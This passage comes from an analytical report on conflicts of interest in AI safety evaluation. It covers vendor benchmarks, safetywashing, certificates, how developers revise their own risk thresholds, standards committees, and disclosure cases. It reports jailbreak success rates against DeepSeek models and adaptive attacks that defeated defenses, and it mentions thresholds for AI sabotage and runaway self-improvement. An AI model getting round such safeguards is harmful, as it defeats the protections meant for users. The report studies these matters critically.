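All of these tests used fixed sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that by adapting their attacks to each defense, researchers got past many defenses that had looked strong.

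### Rankings by companies that sell the remedy

Vectara, which sells tools that let AI models answer questions from a company's documents, has a different interest in its benchmark. Its Hallucination Leaderboard ranks other companies' models by how often they make unsupported claims when summarising an article. Vectara chose the 7,731 articles in the current version and keeps them private. It uses its own commercial detector, HHEM, to classify summaries as containing a hallucination or not.

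When Vectara introduced this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3 percent. Several stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10 percent. Vectara ends the announcement by offering HHEM and a "Hallucination Corrector" to readers who need to reduce hallucinations. Vectara gains when customers worry about hallucinations and trust HHEM to find them, whichever model ranks first.

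The ranking is therefore only as accurate as the detector. If HHEM wrongly flagged 3 percent of accurate summaries, a model that never hallucinated would score 3 percent, almost the same as the leader. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, acknowledges limitations in current detectors and offers a new automated judge that agrees more closely with human ratings. The paper is useful self-criticism but not an independent retest, because it was a Vectara project.

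In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. They used an automated method to try to make R1 comply, and it complied with all 50. Cisco wrote that the test cost less than $50 and used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product. Cisco concluded that businesses should use third-party guardrails, which it sells.

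Cisco also wrote that R1's result contrasted "starkly" with those of other leading models. OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, giving harmful responses 26 percent of the time, according to Fortune (2025). But Meta's Llama 3.1 failed 96 percent of the time, Futurism reports. On 50 prompts, that is 48 failures, two fewer than R1, which is too small a gap to show that R1 was any worse than Llama.

Later tests supported Cisco's main finding. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. NIST sells no guardrails, but it has a national interest in the result, and its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". In *Security Stress Test*, the research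 organisation FAR.AI reports attack success rates of 98 to 100 percent against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model.

Cisco's researchers attacked R1 without any added guardrails and found that the model needed more protection. Cisco's conflict of interest didn't make that finding wrong, but the test didn't show that Cisco's product would provide enough protection. Vectara's ranking has the same gap, because a model's high hallucination rate isn't evidence that a hallucination corrector works.

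### When a safety score measures something else

A benchmark can mislead buyers even if its creators have nothing to sell. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* whether safety scores simply rise as AI models become more capable. They combined each model's results on tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense into a single capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark.

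Scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlated with models' general capability. MT-Bench, for example, rates how well chatbots answer 80 multi-part questions, and researchers use it to measure alignment with human preferences. Its scores had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability, close to the 81.5 percent correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its score rise and advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

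Such an improvement can still be real, because a more capable model may make fewer accidental mistakes. But the same model may be more dangerous if someone wants to misuse it. A better score also doesn't show that the developer's safety work caused the improvement, which matters to a customer paying extra for that work.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) extended this research to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. How a benchmark scored answers predicted its agreement with other benchmarks better than the concept it was meant to measure did. When rankings differ, vendors can choose the benchmark that ranks their models highest, as an issuer of securities can choose the highest credit rating.

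One example is the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question is unanswerable, but a model that reasons badly may pick John just as a biased one would. The accuracy score correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. This is often the only bias result developers report for new commercial models.

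Desai and colleagues also found the opposite pattern on benchmarks for privacy and unsafe behavior, where more capable models tended to do worse, so a developer can't count on scale to improve every safety score. They warn that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may have several distinct parts.

HarmBench, the source of Cisco's prompts, seems to combine several things in one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81 models' answers to 398 of its items and found strong evidence that no single tendency to refuse harmful requests explained the results. One hundred of the items ask for copyrighted text, while 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A company worried about weapons would learn more from the separate scores than from the total. Three other datasets the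 paper considered were too easy to show differences between the models, with average pass rates of 92 to 94 percent.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only predefined, known risks. In 79 percent, the main or only measure was a pass-or-fail rate, which counts a rude joke the same as instructions for an attack if both fail. Only 34 percent stated which risks they left out, so a vendor quoting a score from one of the others has no such warning to remove.

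### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

Buyers can read too much into certificates as well as scores. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to CEPA, a policy research institute. To earn one, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. A private certifier then audits this management system. In January 2026, UKAS accredited the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its scheme for the standard.

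The certificate confirms that the company has a process for managing AI risks. CEPA points out that it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Suppose one company decides to tolerate one dangerous answer in every 100,000 from its medical chatbot, and another tolerates one in 1,000. Both could document the decision, monitor the chatbot, respond to complaints and plausibly earn the certificate, even though the second chatbot would be 100 times as likely to give a dangerous answer.

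As with AIUC-1, buyers should also check the scope, because large technology companies hold certificates for parts of their AI operations, as CEPA reports.

A company that logs failures and makes someone responsible for fixing them should end up with safer products than one that does neither. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given it structure for risk management, data security and privacy. But a company's process is much easier to certify than a model's behavior, which can change with every update. The certificate is therefore easy to include on a checklist, and a hurried buyer may take it as evidence that the model behaves safely, which the auditor did not assess.

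### Who sponsors the threat lists

Some of the companies that cite OWASP's list also help fund OWASP's work on AI. OWASP (2024) announced its sponsorship program together with the 2025 list. The first sponsors included the security companies Lakera, HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks. By March 2026 the project had more than 25,000 members and several new sponsors, including F5, Fujitsu and Straiker, according to OWASP (2026).

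On OWASP's price list, a sponsorship costs $7,500 to $35,000 a year, depending on its level and the company's size. In return, OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* offers the sponsor a logo in each document the project produces, joint webinars and a badge for its own website. OWASP says sponsorship doesn't affect the project's governance, which "remains open and unbiased". The money pays for operations, outreach, education and research, including attack testing, a service some security companies sell.

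OWASP goes further at another of its projects, the OWASP AI Exchange, where it lists participation in developing global AI security guidelines, standards and regulations as a benefit of sponsorship. If non-sponsors can take part on the same terms, this is only a sales pitch; otherwise, sponsors are paying for a say in the criteria customers will use to judge their products.

None of this shows that a sponsor changed the list. OWASP announced the sponsors and the 2025 list at the same time, so sponsorship fees are unlikely to explain why prompt injection came first, although the sponsors' employees could have contributed earlier as volunteers. OWASP also expressed doubt that fool-proof prevention is possible, which a company selling filters is unlikely to have requested.

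Sponsors benefit most clearly from their association with OWASP. OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* page includes a claim of "99% detection accuracy" for Straiker's product. OWASP doesn't present the number as its own finding, but readers may trust it more on OWASP's website than in an advertisement. OWASP could avoid this problem by allowing only names and logos on the page, or by asking sponsors to link each performance claim to the test behind it.

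### Does a control help, or is it enough?

Vendors have a good case for helping to set AI safety standards, because they often see new attacks before anyone else. Lakera says that more than a million people have played its game Gandalf, producing over 35 million pieces of attack data. It has published some of what it learns in 11 datasets, one with 339,000 entries, which other researchers can use to build or test competing filters.

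Lakera also has a reasonable argument for keeping its benchmark private. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* argues that developers have fitted their products so closely to public tests that 99 percent accuracy on one doesn't mean a filter works in practice. PIGuard's results on BIPIA and AgentDojo support this. A private test avoids the problem but requires outsiders to trust the company that chose the questions. A university or public laboratory could hold the questions instead, and Lakera could contribute attacks.

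Vendors' experience has limits, however. People who play a game may not behave like criminals attacking a bank, and a filter company learns more easily about the attacks its product catches than about those it misses. It may also know little about what a customer's agent can do after an attack gets through. Vendors are therefore better placed to show that a control helps than to decide that it is enough. Buyers and standards committees can separate the two by asking:

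- Which harms does the control leave untouched? An input filter won't stop an agent from making an honest mistake with a customer's money.
- Who chose the test items, and has someone without a competing product repeated the test on text from the system that will use the control?
- How many attacks did the control miss, and how much harmless activity did it block at the same setting?
- Did the testers adapt their attacks to this control, or did they use a fixed set?
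- What could the company achieve with the same money by removing a tool, limiting a permission, requiring human approval or waiting for more evidence?
- How much damage could the system do if the control failed completely? If the company could accept that damage, the control only has to help. If it couldn't, the control has to be close to perfect, and the company should consider giving the system less access or not deploying it yet.

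## How do AI developers shape the criteria by which they are judged?

For the most capable AI models, the developer usually decides which controls are enough before any buyer can ask about them. Developers also influence the criteria by which others judge them. They write their own safety frameworks, which some laws then require them to follow. They also help shape industry codes that governments adopt, and their employees sit on committees that write technical standards.

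### Laws that leave the thresholds open

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois also requires annual audits.

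All three laws quantify the harm they aim to prevent. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. But the developer largely decides how capable a model must be before it needs stricter safeguards, and how much risk may remain afterwards. Under SB 53, a framework must disclose how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer can meet that requirement by disclosing a lenient threshold.

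A developer that sets its own safety threshold can later change it and comply with the new one. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, executives and safety staff may propose changes, and the legal department oversees them. Two boards or board committees review material changes, and OpenAI publishes those changes and its reasons within 30 days. The process doesn't require a regulator's approval.

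OpenAI and Anthropic each keep voluntary documents separate from the ones they write to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader who finds a striking promise in a voluntary document should therefore check whether the legal one repeats it.

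Lawmakers have a good reason to leave the details open. In its explanation of the RSP's third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability levels set in advance had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. A legislature would have faced the same difficulty and would probably have taken longer to correct a bad threshold. But a developer that corrects its own threshold also decides when its own product needs expensive safeguards.

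### How the thresholds have moved

The table gives some of the changes recorded in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, with the reasons the companies gave.

| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own leads to more testing, and no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | At the level first chosen, this ability doesn't call for them |
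| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full testing after six months of improvements to a model, up from three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion is no longer a risk category in the framework | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm, and other policies cover it |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security measures against model theft no longer have to stop any sophisticated insider | Misuse by many users is a bigger concern than theft by a few employees |
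| May 2026 | Anthropic | A new definition of when a model could help create novel biological or chemical weapons | It follows the threat of concern more closely |

Each reason is plausible, but most of the changes also made the policy easier for the developer to follow. For example, Anthropic (2026) admits in a log of changes to the policy that it completed one round of tests three days late before it doubled the testing interval. It said the delay had produced better tests, which may well be true. But Anthropic was reviewing its own work when it extended a deadline it had missed, and an outside reviewer would at least have asked whether adding a week to the original three months would be enough.

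In May 2026, Anthropic's weapons threshold became harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. In the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model crossed it by significantly helping a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since the change, the model has had to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Nobody can say whether the new threshold is stricter overall without knowing which models would cross it.

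Anthropic has also added thresholds. In October 2024 it introduced one for AI that speeds up AI research, because rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to assess new dangers. It has since rewritten that threshold several times:

1. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.
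2. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.
3. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy left out the entry-level test. The remaining threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A separate entry covered models with opportunities for serious sabotage, one of the main concerns behind the lower level.
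4. In April, Anthropic specified that AI progress as a whole had to double. Doubling the productivity of its researchers would not be enough.
5. In July, it ruled out cases in which progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

The last two changes are easier to follow with numbers. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Now suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain to threefold, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains. This wouldn't meet the threshold under the July wording, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained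 rate from before AI contributed much.

Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend gives less reason to expect it. This position is coherent, but it means that a company could rely heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold on this ground. The company would still cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

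A developer also judges whether its own models have crossed its risk thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff for its February 2026 Risk Report, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. These staff know better than anyone what the model can do, but their answers could slow down the company they work for. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the next report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

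METR published that review on November 5. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before the amendment, it had written that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold by itself.

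This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep redefining the threshold to avoid reaching it. The July wording counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed, so the company could make the announcement early. But an outside body might have made the same decision sooner. Zvi (2026) predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, the developer will change the line or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act as if a line had been crossed when a model is obviously dangerous. If he is right, a threshold mostly guides the developer's judgment, and outsiders can rely on it only as far as they trust that judgment.

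### If a competitor is less careful

Both companies have also made some safeguards depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI introduced its clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), which allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its stated reason is that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

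To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

The conditions leave OpenAI a lot of room. If a competitor's safeguards stopped half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95 percent, OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 60 percent and still be more protective, although eight times as many dangerous requests would get through. OpenAI would have to conclude that this added little to the overall risk, but it makes that assessment itself, and the conclusion is easy to reach if anyone can get the same help from the competitor. Other developers' releases matter even without the clause, because OpenAI's safety advisers consider, among other things, the risk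 those releases already pose when deciding whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Now it said it could not commit to the industry recommendations by itself. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited the ambiguity of its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

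Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with one is containing the risk. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has two close competitors and only one is careful. Anthropic said in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the current version of the policy says it would strongly consider doing so.

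Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as dropping a pledge to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who led the rewrite replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the same post on LessWrong finds this inadequate, because a company that meant its commitment to be conditional could have written that down.

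In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it wouldn't keep. GovAI also fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

That fear seems reasonable. The collective-action argument is sound but limited. A pause by one developer may achieve little if the others continue, but a developer under commercial pressure has an interest in finding its competitors careless and usually has incomplete information about them. If several developers have such clauses, one reckless company could also lead all the others to lower their safeguards. A shared minimum set by someone other than the developers would avoid this problem, and both companies have reason to want one if they mean what they say about competition.

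### The European standards committee

Companies have a less direct influence through European standards. Harmonised standards are the technical standards that support the EU's AI Act for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Under Article 40, once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a system that meets it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove its compliance in another way, but it must then persuade an assessor or regulator without that presumption. A weak clause in a standard can therefore weaken the legal requirement in practice.

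In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does most of this work. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, nominate experts, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the result. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 percent of the 143 committee members it identified came from companies or consultancies.

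The count shows who has the time and money to attend, but it is a poor measure of power. It groups consultants with employees of the large AI developers, although a consultant may work for a small business or a public authority. Makers of medical devices and industrial machines also have different interests from companies that sell general-purpose models. And a corporate majority in the room isn't a majority of votes. Since 2023, EU law has allowed only national standards bodies to make the main decisions on standards the Commission requests, which makes it harder to pack a meeting as the steel companies did in the plastic conduit case.

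Experts settle much of a standard's content before any vote, so companies that can afford to send people to every drafting session have an advantage. EU rules require standards bodies to encourage participation by consumers, trade unions and small businesses, and the EU funds organisations that represent them. These organisations can comment and object, but they don't vote, and they rarely have as many people to send as those companies do.

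The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. The first draft standard, on how providers manage quality, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC also approved exceptional measures to speed up the rest. Small groups of experts could finish delayed drafts, and a standard that had passed the earlier vote could skip the final one. Faster work helps companies that need to know what the law requires, but it also gives the members of the small groups more influence. The membership of those groups would therefore be more informative than a count of the whole committee.

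### Industry codes that governments adopt

Companies can also agree on good practice among themselves and wait for a government to refer to it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on, for example, how to test for dangerous capabilities and what a safety framework should contain.

This guidance has no legal force of its own. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe how its framework incorporates national, international and industry standards, so advice that developers wrote together can become the benchmark for normal practice. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names the forum, which OpenAI helped to found, among the groups whose feedback it may use to identify risks, alongside academics, independent experts and governments. The same document credits METR with the original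 proposal for responsible scaling policies, so developers also take ideas from the people who evaluate them.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models, went through a more open process. Independent experts chaired the drafting, nearly 1,000 participants could comment, and the Commission published the final text in July 2025 after three drafts.

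Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that large developers had enjoyed privileged access to the drafting of the EU's AI code of practice. The drafters held dedicated workshops for companies that provide the models, while most other participants had fewer opportunities to speak to them. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". A practical argument for this difference is that drafters need to know whether a company can carry out a requirement. There is less reason to keep the discussions private, since that prevents critics from hearing and correcting misleading claims.

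Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks every provider was to assess, but the third draft moved it to a list for possible consideration. Lobbying by developers could explain the change, but so could advice from experts who considered the risk too hard to measure or better covered by other laws.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the code's drafters kept a requirement to assess harmful manipulation in the final version three months later. OpenAI signed the code, and its Frontier Governance Framework now covers manipulation, including attempts to influence elections. However, OpenAI has set no capability tiers for manipulation, although it has three each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and it calls its approach exploratory. The code requires OpenAI to assess this risk, but OpenAI still largely decides what level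 of it is unacceptable.

A voluntary code also gives large companies influence unrelated to their expertise, because a code that no major developer signs is of little use. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Drafters who expect such a refusal may soften a requirement before any company asks them to.

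### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to serve the public come to serve the companies they regulate. Critics usually allege it when a company gets weak rules, but some also accuse AI developers that ask for strict ones, because strict rules can hold back competitors. Yandle gave the example of bootleggers, who benefited from bans on Sunday liquor sales because the bans closed legal sellers.

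In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Sacks had a financial interest too, since his venture capital firm invests in start-ups.

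SB 53 is weak evidence for the charge. If the law costs a covered company $2 million a year, that is at most 0.4 percent of its revenue, and smaller start-ups are exempt from the main duties. The bill's official sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). All three are advocacy groups. Developers may still have influenced the bill, since sponsors can borrow ideas from anyone, and Anthropic says policies like its own helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code.

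Those laws require developers to have the kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. A developer with a framework and a team to maintain it has less to do than one starting from nothing. The suspicion of capture has more substance here, although the advantage is more likely to be over other large developers. Developers benefit as much from the laws' omission of set thresholds, because following their own thresholds is far less burdensome than meeting ones set by law.

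Anthropic's more recent proposals would bind developers more tightly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on self-improving AI and on the pace of the most advanced models. Whether this would help Anthropic depends on the design, since a limit that holds back only the most advanced developer would let others catch up, while one that slows everyone equally would protect whoever is ahead when it begins.

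Amodei is open about some of Anthropic's interests. He writes that the company can do more to move others towards safer practices when it is in the lead. He also writes that its reputation for responsibility attracted many of its recruits and sometimes attracts customers. A reputation for safety is therefore commercially valuable to Anthropic, whether its proposals are good or bad.

### Expertise or control over the outcome

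People drafting safety standards need some of what developers tell them. If a proposed test takes six weeks and a company releases a model every two months, the drafters should know that. Here the developer gives reasons that other people can check, and an independent expert with the same facts should reach much the same conclusion. But a company can also get a requirement changed when its reasons are poor, by outlasting its opponents, threatening not to sign, or being the only party present.

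The best evidence of developers' influence would be a record that links each change in a draft standard to the comment that prompted it. Researchers could then compare how often drafters accepted proposals from developers and from others, and whether they gave a technical reason. Developers may have a higher acceptance rate because their proposals are better informed, so stronger evidence of undue influence would be cases where drafters accepted a developer's claim that a test was impractical when academics had already run it, or rejected a consumer group's proposal and later adopted the same one from a company.

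Researchers can also compare the criteria a developer writes for itself with those outsiders write for the same risk. For persuasion, the outsiders' criteria were stricter. One case is weak evidence of a general pattern, but many developers now publish frameworks, so researchers could repeat the comparison for each risk and company.

If a developer loosens a threshold in its own framework shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one, the change deserves more suspicion than one made a year earlier. Developers could make this easy to check by testing each new model against both the old and new wording and publishing both results. Under this practice, when Anthropic changed its research threshold in July 2026, it would have had to state whether its models met the April version. Readers could then see what the new wording changed in practice and judge Anthropic's reasons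 for it.

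## Does it help to disclose or give up the interest?

A person or company with a conflict of interest can disclose it or give up the interest that causes it. Disclosure is much more common because it costs less. Even giving up the interest usually leaves part of the conflict in place, as it did in a 2024 dispute over a California AI bill.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes and hire outside auditors. In July 2024, while the legislature was still considering the bill, Hendrycks's company Gray Swan, which he had co-founded, launched publicly with tools for testing and securing AI models.

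The news site Pirate Wires accused Hendrycks of helping to create a market that his own company could serve. It claimed the lobbying arm had effectively written the bill, and noted that Hendrycks had testified for the bill on July 2. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the lobbying arm, had described its role as technical advice. He said state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, and his staff made the final decisions.

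Hendrycks replied that the bill required only compliance audits, which an accounting firm could carry out, and that Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. Pirate Wires objected that the auditors would still need test data, which Gray Swan's tools could supply. The objection is plausible, because a company can profit from an audit requirement without doing the audits itself.

On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that it was not a compliance auditing company and would not become one. It took no position on the bill and said it would not design products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

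Divestment meant that Hendrycks would no longer make money if the bill helped Gray Swan grow. But he had already promoted the bill while he owned the stake, so anyone who suspected that it favored Gray Swan still had to read the bill to find out. He also kept working with the company, which he had founded, and founders tend to want their companies to succeed even if they own no shares. Gray Swan's other owners had the same financial interest as before.

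How a founder divests can matter too. A founder who sells shares while a bill is pending may get a price that already reflects the bill's chances of passing, and so still profit from it. Gray Swan's statement doesn't specify whether Hendrycks would sell his shares or give them away.

The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company shares. It later added that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and that the $20 million referred to shares in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that he advised xAI for $1 a year and Scale AI for $12, with no shares in either. These choices suggest that money isn't his main motive. He could still have other secondary interests that nobody can divest, such as recognition or the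 success of a cause he has worked on for years.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no one can know whether Gray Swan would have gained from it. Some of the bill's opponents also had interests of their own. Astral Codex Ten quotes a complaint about a Fortune article by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who opposed the bill. According to the complaint, the article didn't mention that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. Disclosure rules that apply only to people who sell safety tools would miss interests like this one.

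### Interests stated openly

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI is a non-profit that wants outside auditors to examine the leading AI developers, but it doesn't plan to sell audits itself. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking. Its donors included AIUC, which sells certificates and insurance for AI agents, and Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations.

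Brundage told Kahn that AIUC donated to AVERI because it saw the value of audits that check compliance with the standards it writes. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he added that no donor provided a majority of the money. He also disclosed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered AVERI free use of their models, so some of the companies AVERI wants audited have also offered it support.

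This is better than most funding statements, but it leaves out the amounts. AIUC could have given $10,000 or $3.7 million without providing a majority of the $7.5 million. AVERI could easily manage without the smaller sum, but the larger one would be almost half its funds. The amount matters most when AVERI works on subjects close to AIUC's business. For example, Brundage lists insurance pricing that takes audits into account among the policies AVERI is interested in.

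Schellman, the audit firm, has a more direct interest in the rules for auditors. In the White House accord of September 29, large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), argues in *Schellman CEO*, a November article for Fortune, that the accord doesn't define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work.

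A note above Desai's article states that Schellman provides the services the article discusses. The note is well placed, because readers learn of her interest before they reach her argument, but it is too general. Desai calls the joint offering from AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs "a promising step", and the note doesn't mention that Schellman has a business relationship with AIUC, as the first firm it accredited to audit against its standard.

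The minimum qualifications she proposes could help Schellman by keeping out new competitors, while the independent reviewers could hurt it by finding mistakes in its work. Knowing her interest helps a reader look for both effects, but doesn't settle whether the proposals are good.

### FrontierMath's late disclosure

Late disclosure can make people distrust work they might otherwise have accepted. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved just over 25 percent of them. Epoch had reported scores below 2 percent for other models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only around the time of the o3 announcement.

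In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the problems complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI then published more details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see both the problems and the solutions. For a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, OpenAI would see only the problems.

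Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only before the o3 announcement. The funder could therefore veto disclosure of its own interest. Epoch also admitted that the contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians who wrote problems that an AI company was paying. Many of them didn't know, so they couldn't consider this when deciding whether to contribute.

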